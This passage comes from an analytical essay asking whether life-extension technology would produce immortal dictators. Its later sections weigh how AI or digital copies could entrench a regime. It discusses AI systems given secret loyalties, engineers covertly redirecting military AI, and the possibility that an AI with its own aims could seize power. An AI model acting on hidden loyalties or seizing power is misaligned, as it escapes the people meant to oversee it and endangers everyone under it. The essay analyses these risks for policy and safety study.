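| 100 years | 4 | 43% | 15% |
| 300 years | 12 | 81% | 38% |
| 1,000 years | 40 | Over 99% | 80% |

An ageless ruler with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing power each year would have only a 26% chance of falling within 300 years. So a 4% opening, which looks negligible in any one case, becomes important over centuries.

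The table assumes that each ruler's death has the same chance of ending the regime, which probably overstates how often ageing brings regimes down. A regime that has already survived two successions, like North Korea's, may be better than most at surviving a third. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data cover 66 years, and few regimes lost more than two or three rulers to natural causes in that time, so the data cannot show how quickly the risk of collapse accumulates over successive deaths.

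### Lenin, Stalin and the next tyrant

De Grey's third reply, as Rubin summarises it in The New Atlantis, is that one lasting tyrant may be better than a succession of tyrants, each worse than the last. De Grey's example is that Lenin would have been better than Stalin. Lenin died at 53 after a series of strokes, and a treatment for ageing might have kept him alive.

Rubin questions how different the two men were, but his main answer is that the tyrant would change. If absolute power corrupts absolutely, life under an ageless tyrant should get worse. Lorrey (2002), in the same mailing-list thread as Broderick, predicted instead that ageing dictators given more time might realise they could do good without firing squads.

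There is a little evidence on this. Jones and Olken quote the same maxim, from the historian Lord Acton, and test whether growth improved more after the deaths of long-serving leaders. Neither a leader's age nor his years in office predicted how growth would change. Their paper also cites Clague and colleagues, who found that property and contract rights tend to improve the longer an autocrat stays in power. A ruler who expects to stay for decades has some reason to look after the economy he taxes.

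This counts against Rubin's claim as a general law, though there is no data on tyrants who live past 200. Growth is also a poor measure of cruelty. Stalin's Great Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution both began more than a decade into their rule.

A simpler weakness of De Grey's reply is that it depends on which tyrant we start with. If successors vary and we know nothing else about them, a mild dictator will probably be followed by someone worse, and an exceptionally brutal one by someone better. The reply may work for Lenin, but it fails for Stalin, whose successors killed far fewer people, and the immortal dictators objection is mostly about men like him.

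Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and a transhumanist, took up the argument in the comments under Rubin's post. He could not see why one tyrant gaining experience was worse for him than old tyrants handing over to young ones. "The problem of tyranny is not bound to particular tyrants," he wrote, and he did not think that humanity had begun to leave tyranny behind because people died young. (He also expected AI to change the picture far more than longer lives would.)

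Rubin asked him whether he would rather live under a tyrant who handles succession badly, so that nobody knows what will follow his death, or one who wants a thousand-year Reich and will be alive to rule it. The two had been arguing about Genghis Khan, and Rubin's point was that nobody has to worry about his plans any more because he is dead.

Neither of them made full use of the Mongol Empire as an example. Genghis Khan's death in 1227 did not help his neighbours, because his heirs conquered much more than he had. But when the fourth great khan, Möngke, died in 1259, his brothers fought over the succession and the empire broke apart. Yudkowsky is right that tyranny can outlive a tyrant, and the first death in a dynasty may well change nothing, but a later death may still weaken the regime.

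### Relying on the spread of democracy

De Grey also replies that the spread of democracy will stop tyrannies from arising. The lifespan.io article makes the same case with charts from Our World in Data, which showed that democracies had been multiplying for 200 years, autocracies had been declining since the mid-1970s, and four out of five people living under autocracy were in China. The author thought the chance of a dictator ruling for 150 years was slim, since treatments that could extend life indefinitely were at least a few decades away.

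The trend has since reversed. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg publishes the most detailed annual survey of democracy, using ratings of countries by thousands of experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Autocracies contained 74% of the world's people, up from 50% in 2005. The level of democracy for the average person had fallen back to where it was in 1978. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic.

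Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022, updated April 2026) reports that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. Much of that drop comes from India, which V-Dem classes as an autocracy but another leading index still classes as a democracy. Even with India counted as a democracy, well over half the world's population lives under autocracy, and China accounts for less than a third of those people.

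None of this shows that democracy is finished. Our World in Data notes that it also retreated in the 1930s and in the 1960s and 1970s, and recovered both times. Nord and colleagues report that 70% of autocracies that start to democratise succeed. But events since the exchange between Rubin and de Grey have supported Rubin's criticism, that nobody could know that democracy was here to stay, more than de Grey's confidence that it was.

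Even a steady rise in democracy would not fully answer the objection, since one surviving dictatorship is enough to produce an ageless dictator. And if democracy rises and falls in waves, a treatment that arrives during a low point could keep an unusually large number of autocrats in office.

### Term limits

Sandberg proposes term limits for people who cling to their posts. In his data, democratic leaders generally leave after one or two terms, and he suggested extending the idea to ordinary work, so that perhaps nobody should hold the same job for more than a century. He was thinking mainly of academia. He expects ageless professors to be a bigger problem than ageless dictators because they would get steadily better at academic intrigue.

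This might suit universities and companies, but dictators, as a commenter under Howard's post observed, simply nullify such limits.

Recent history supports the commenter's point. China's 1982 constitution limited presidents to two consecutive terms, partly to prevent another Mao, and in 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the limit for Xi Jinping. Russia's 2020 constitutional changes reset the count of Putin's terms, allowing him to stay until 2036. El Salvador's legislature allowed unlimited presidential re-election in July 2025, and Chad's parliament did the same that October. Uganda abolished its term limit in 2005, and in 2017, when Yoweri Museveni was 73, it abolished a rule that barred anyone over 75 from running for president.

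Term limits still have some use despite these cases. Most future dictators start out with less than total power, and a term limit forces them to break a clear, public rule while other people can still resist. That resistance would matter more if people were ageless, since a president who abolished the limit might gain a century in office instead of a decade.

Term limits prevented a president for life in authoritarian Mexico. The Institutional Revolutionary Party and its forerunners governed from 1929 to 2000, and from the 1930s every president left after a single six-year term, usually having picked his successor. Mexico's experience also supports Yudkowsky's argument, because one party held power for 71 years while its presidents kept changing.

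### Whether societies need generations to pass

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks the problem goes far beyond rulers. He argues in an essay for the magazine Persuasion that people form their basic outlook by early adulthood and seldom change it, so society adapts largely because one generation replaces another. He told Walker in *AGI and the Recommencement of History* that without this turnover "you'd never have social change".

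He had made the argument earlier in *What are the Possibilities and the Pitfalls in Aging Research* (2003), a debate with Ron Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason. There he called life extension a negative externality, something each person rationally wants but that harms everyone else. As evidence he said that only people over 65 still voted Communist in the former Soviet Union. He considered a ban unworkable and did not ask for one.

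Bailey replied that free societies already have ways of removing "dead wood". Bill Gates started his own company before he was 40 instead of waiting for promotion at IBM, and elections let people in their forties become president. Caplan fears an ageless Stalin but agrees with Bailey on this point, writing on Econlib that there are plenty of "non-lethal ways" to overcome the influence of the past, such as opening a competing firm.

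Fukuyama also assumes that people who no longer aged would still become more rigid in their thinking. Some of that rigidity may come from an ageing brain or, as Lorrey argued, from being too old to start again after a failure. Wiblin mentioned British research which found that people's political views were stable in middle age but became more changeable after retirement, and that dementia was not the reason.

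Bailey and Caplan are more convincing where people are free to found a rival firm or party. People lack that freedom under a dictatorship, so Fukuyama's point has more force there. The regime's senior officials would stop ageing along with the ruler, and no younger generation would replace them.

Major changes in dictatorships have not always required a new generation of leaders. Deng Xiaoping was 74 when he took control of China in 1978, and had been a Communist for more than fifty years. He was able to change the country's course while others of Mao's generation were still alive, but only after Mao himself had died.

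## Whether the replies hold when AI or digital copies keep a ruler in power

Most advocates wrote these replies with medicine in mind. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Why Eradicating Age-related Diseases is Unlikely to Create Immortal Dictators*, a repost of the lifespan.io argument, covers only "rejuvenation biotechnology". Sandberg's model takes the records of past rulers and removes ageing, but those rulers all depended on human soldiers and officials.

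In his comment under Rubin's post in The New Atlantis, Yudkowsky wrote that he was really expecting an AI scenario, and "that's a whole different order of story". He added that if an AI left people enough freedom for one of them to become a tyrant, the absence of aging would not make him fear that tyrant much more. He had in mind an AI that decides for itself how far to interfere in human affairs, and did not discuss a dictator who uses obedient AI to stay in power.

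There are three ways that might happen, and they need very different technology.

An ageless human ruler could replace his police, soldiers and officials with AI. Police forces already use facial recognition, and armies fly drones that can steer themselves to a target, but every dictator still needs a great many people to carry out his orders. Medical treatments to stop ageing are further off than AI that could replace those people.

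A ruler could also have his mind copied into software, a speculative technology called whole-brain emulation. In 2024 scientists published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and reproducing a working mind would take much more than a wiring diagram.

A ruler could also die and leave behind AI systems that go on enforcing his instructions. This requires no progress on ageing or brain copying, but the AI would have to be able to run a state and keep following his instructions as he meant them. A distant precedent is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s so that a small crew could launch nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders.

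Digital persistence is the survival of a ruler or a ruler's aims in software, either through a digital copy of the ruler or through AI that keeps pursuing those aims after the ruler dies.

### Soldiers who never change sides

Sandberg's reassuring result depends on human disloyalty. In Wiblin and Harris, he says that few dictators die at home in bed and that most fall to "the other scary people they surround themselves with". Uprisings often depend on disloyalty too. Ceausescu, for example, fled Bucharest in December 1989 after the army stopped defending him.

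In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine what happens when a leader no longer needs all these people. Their main subject is how a small group could seize power, but the same changes would help a dictator keep it. They worry about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems given secret loyalties during development, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems.

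In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) apply the point to regimes already in power. If AI does the work of the security forces and shares the regime's aims, the security forces cannot launch a coup or stand aside while somebody else does. A rebellion would then have to defeat them, which it could not do if the regime were strong enough.

Svolik's figures on how autocrats fall give a rough idea of how much this matters. Coups account for 68% of the removals he counted, and foreign intervention for only 5%. Suppose Sandberg's ageless dictators, who each have a 1 in 16 chance of losing power in any year, lose it to these causes in the same proportions.

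| What loyal AI prevents | Remaining hazard per year | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 16 | 0.16% |
| Coups | 1 in 50 | 13% |
| Coups, uprisings and assassinations | 1 in 303 | 72% |

Caplan's ageless Stalin needed a risk of losing power of about 1 in 290. That looked far too low for a ruler surrounded by ambitious men, but it is about right if obedient machines replace those men and only foreign armies can remove him. The calculation is crude because Svolik's figures leave out rulers who left office by constitutional means, and foreign governments might attack such a regime more or less often than they attacked past ones.

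The argument that AI could keep a ruler in power also assumes that the machines obey him. People have to train, repair and update them, and an engineer who secretly made the army's software loyal to someone else would not need the support of any officers to stage a coup. AI could therefore make coups easier for the few people with the right access, while making them impossible for everyone else.

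A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that anyone who takes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to keep it in check, so an AI with its own aims could very easily seize power. The dictator's rule would then end, but his subjects still wouldn't be free.

The changeover would also be risky for the ruler, because officers who see machines replacing them have a reason to act while they still command troops. His danger could be greatest just before the machines make him safe. De Grey's reply that people can still depose an ageless tyrant holds during this period but is much weaker afterwards.

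Some of Rubin's commenters were more hopeful about technology in general. Simon Dufour thought faster communication would help people organise against tyrants, and another commenter expected decentralised technology to make tyranny "logistically impossible". A third replied that Iran's government had used video footage to identify protesters and arrest them quietly weeks later. Rubin mentioned the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, whose huge network of informants made even private conversation dangerous. The Stasi needed those informants because only people could listen. A regime with AI can monitor everyone at once without recruiting informants from the population. Encrypted messages may still help the opposition, but this surveillance is a real advantage for the regime.

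### How many copies a ruler would need

AI guards might protect an ageless ruler from most assassins, but an accident or an infection could still kill him because he would have only one body. A ruler who existed as software could keep backups and so survive the loss of any one copy.

In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) calculate how much backups help. Anyone with a fixed risk of death per year will die eventually. They then suppose there are N copies in different places, each with an independent probability μ of being destroyed in a given year. The probability of losing them all in the same year is μᴺ. As long as one copy survives, it can replace the others before the next year begins.

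With a 10% yearly risk for each copy, the results are:

| Copies | Chance of losing all in one year | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Any fixed number of copies still fails in the end. To have some chance of surviving for ever, the ruler has to keep adding copies, and the paper's main result is that he can add them very slowly. If N(t) is the number of copies in year t, the chance of surviving for ever is the product of all the yearly chances,

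P = (1 − μᴺ⁽¹⁾) × (1 − μᴺ⁽²⁾) × (1 − μᴺ⁽³⁾) × …

Sandberg and Armstrong prove that the ruler has a nonzero chance of surviving forever if his number of copies grows as the logarithm of time to a base a between 1 and 1/μ, where μ is each copy's chance of being destroyed in a given period. It is enough to add one copy each time his age is multiplied by a.

Suppose the ruler starts with three copies and adds a fourth after year 1, a fifth after year 5, a sixth after year 25, and so on, multiplying the year by five each time. Each extra copy cuts the yearly risk to a tenth. After the second period, each period lasts five times as long as the one before, so its total risk is half as large. The risk is 0.1% in year 1, then 0.04%, 0.02%, 0.01% and so on for the periods that follow. The sum never exceeds 0.18%, so the ruler has a 99.8% chance of surviving forever. After a million years he needs only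 12 copies.

If he added a copy only each time his age grew tenfold, his total risk of dying would be the same in every period, and he would eventually die. The base therefore has to be less than 1/μ, which is 10 here.

Copies protect a ruler less well if they can be lost together, and Sandberg and Armstrong call independence "in practice a very hard problem". Copies that orbit the same unstable star may die together, a large collection of backups could attract terrorists, and the system that detects and replaces lost copies may itself fail. If these shared risks only reduce the benefit of each extra copy, the ruler can compensate by making more. But more copies don't help against an event that destroys all of them, and Sandberg and Armstrong expect such events to be the main danger in reality. If an event like this has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that at least one of three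 copies lasts a century falls from 90% to 33%, and even a million copies raise it only to 37%.

A dictator's copies would share many risks. They would have the same enemies, and because they would run similar software, an attacker who found a flaw in one could use it against the rest.

The mathematics also concerns whether a ruler survives, not whether he keeps power. Napoleon lived for almost six years after Waterloo, most of them as a British prisoner on Saint Helena. A deposed dictator's backups might similarly last for centuries on hardware that someone else controls.

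In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him closely, then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders left it alone.

But copies of Stalin would be a strange choice of subordinates for him. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people want things for themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict. Each copy would have Stalin's ambition and his suspicion of rivals, and only one could be in charge. The regime could edit the copies to make them obedient, but then its stability would come from the editing, and any obedient AI would work as well.

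### A dead ruler's instructions

Most dictatorships survive a dictator's death, but each death carries some risk for the regime, because the next leader may want something different. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove that risk. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

The first requirement is a durable record of what the ruler wanted. Written instructions leave gaps, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a new technology. An AI that had learnt the ruler's views in detail could answer such questions long after the ruler's death. The regime could protect the AI's data from corruption by storing many copies and correcting any that differed from the majority. With copies on several continents, no local disaster would destroy them all.

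Keeping an AI's aims fixed is harder, because an AI that runs a country has to keep learning, and what it learns might change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the original system and starting a fresh copy of it whenever a difficult question comes up. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US constitution. The regime could give several fresh copies the same facts in different orders and compare their answers, to check that the outcome did not depend on how the case was presented. It could also reset working systems often and have less experienced versions supervise more experienced ones.

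If some argument kept changing the machines' aims, a cautious regime could ban discussion of it. An extremely cautious regime could stop all philosophy and scientific research.

Finally, the regime would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues assume here that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons or a rival power. They conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years.

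The older replies do not work when AI or digital copies keep a ruler in power, because no one can assassinate the ruler and no ambitious deputy is waiting to take over. De Grey's comparison of Lenin with Stalin no longer applies, since the regime has no successors, better or worse, and a reformer like Gorbachev could never reach the top.

The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* is much more detailed than what came before it. Holden Karnofsky, who had used lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history, admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. But *AGI and Lock-in* is about whether lock-in would be feasible and says little about how likely it is. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about keeping AI faithful than about storing information or preventing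 revolt. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced AI will pursue the aims its makers intended. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant regime would face an easier version of this problem, since it could manage with human-level AI and use slow, expensive safety methods without worrying about competitors.

A dictator who controls only one country lacks that dominance. Foreign armies could still destroy his machines, as they destroyed Hitler's regime, unless new technology made defence much easier than attack.

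### What withholding life extension would still prevent

Two of the advocates' factual replies are that somebody will remove the tyrant and that dictators already have heirs who keep things much as they were. AI makes both much weaker. It also weakens the critics' case for keeping ageing. If machines can carry out a ruler's aims after he dies, his death no longer protects anyone, and letting everybody else grow old so that he dies achieves very little.

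Timing also makes the critics' position harder to defend. MacAskill expects AGI to speed up technology enough to deliver indefinite lifespans. A government that held back ageing research for 30 years might find that AI had produced the treatment anyway, at about the same time as it made loyal AI soldiers possible.

The break-even calculation depends on the risk that ageless rulers add to whatever risk AI already creates. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century, by all routes, below 1%. Even if withholding life extension for the whole century removed all of that risk, each year of delay would reduce it by at most 0.01 percentage points. If only people now alive count, a year's delay must reduce the risk by 0.46 points to break even. If everyone born under a tyranny lasting 10,000 years also counts, the threshold falls to 0.0036 points. Delay might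 then be worthwhile, but only if at least about a third of the total risk depended on rulers not ageing.

How much life extension raises the risk of lock-in might depend partly on what a dictator wants. A ruler devoted to an ideology has a reason to control what happens after he dies, but one who mainly wants luxury and obedience does not. Mobutu, for example, would have gained little from a machine that governed Zaire in his name after his death. MacAskill notes that indefinite life would give selfish rulers a reason to control the long-term future too, since they would enjoy the benefits of power for much longer and "mere self-interest would do". Withholding life extension would therefore do more to prevent lock-in by selfish rulers than by fanatics.

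Dictators may also hesitate to build a machine successor because it could take over early, as a human heir might. A ruler who does not age can put off building one indefinitely.

But a living ruler does not need a perfect plan at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to make themselves secure for the next twenty, and then for forty more. If they have a 90% chance of getting through each stage, they have a 48% chance of completing seven stages, which cover 1,270 years. A ruler who instead faced a 10% risk of losing power every decade would have about a 1 in 650,000 chance of lasting that long. Life extension would let one person carry out every stage, though a party or an AI system could do the same.

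### How advocates and sceptics have answered

Advocates of life extension have said very little about rulers who use AI or digital copies to stay in power. *Autocracy Not Transhumanism Is the Real Threat* (2025), written after Putin and Xi's conversation in Beijing, blames their autocratic ambitions rather than the technology they discussed. That is a fair answer to the Christian critics it addresses, who had attacked the two men as transhumanists. But the paper doesn't consider how much more an autocrat could achieve with AI.

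*Immortality: A Beginner's Guide*, a set of questions and answers on the forum LessWrong, has an entry headed "An eternal dictator?" The entry repeats de Grey's question about how many dictatorships ended because the dictator grew old, and suggests that a longer life might make rulers less greedy. The guide mentions AI only in connection with jobs and retirement.

The newest reply, *Can We Use Longevity to Achieve Global Peace?* (Zhavoronkov, June 2026), is by the head of a company that looks for life-extending drugs. Zhavoronkov calls it "analytically lazy" to confuse ageing with regime change, because term limits, party rules and constitutions replace leaders. He expects AI to speed up drug development and help pay for pensions, but does not discuss what it would do for a leader who wants to ignore the constitution. Institutions restrain such a leader only if the people with guns enforce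 the rules against him.

Advocates could strengthen this reply by arguing that AI soldiers could be built to obey the law and refuse a president who tried to stay beyond his term. MacAskill's example of a constitution enforced by AGI would work as well for a liberal constitution as for a tyrant's, and Finnveden and colleagues list democratic decision-making among the aims that AI could preserve. Term limits would then be harder to break than ever. That outcome depends on who controls the machines when governments first deploy them, and an existing dictatorship is unlikely to choose soldiers that would disobey its ruler.

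People who study lock-in raise the more developed doubts. 80,000 Hours points out that a totalitarian regime would have to arise, come to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, while other countries tried to stop it. It gives a dictator who had the technology and tried to entrench himself permanently only a 5% chance of success. Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand more. Both estimates are guesses, but they are closer than they look, because Caplan's works out to about half a percentage point per century.

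The economist Robin Hanson objects to the word "forever". In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that even a power that dominated the Earth for a very long time would face competition from alien civilisations in about a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens could end a lock-in. That would not help people living under the regime before then, and a tyranny can ruin the future without lasting forever. Clare quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts even a dystopia that ends as an existential catastrophe if humanity would probably never recover its potential afterwards.

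Rulers can also change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goal they could not later change, and MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might give up power. He does not think this likely, because moral progress often depends on open argument and a dictator does not have to listen to anyone who disagrees with him. Still, an ageless dictator could change his mind after 200 years of life, whereas machines built to preserve a dead dictator's aims would block any change to them, even an improvement.
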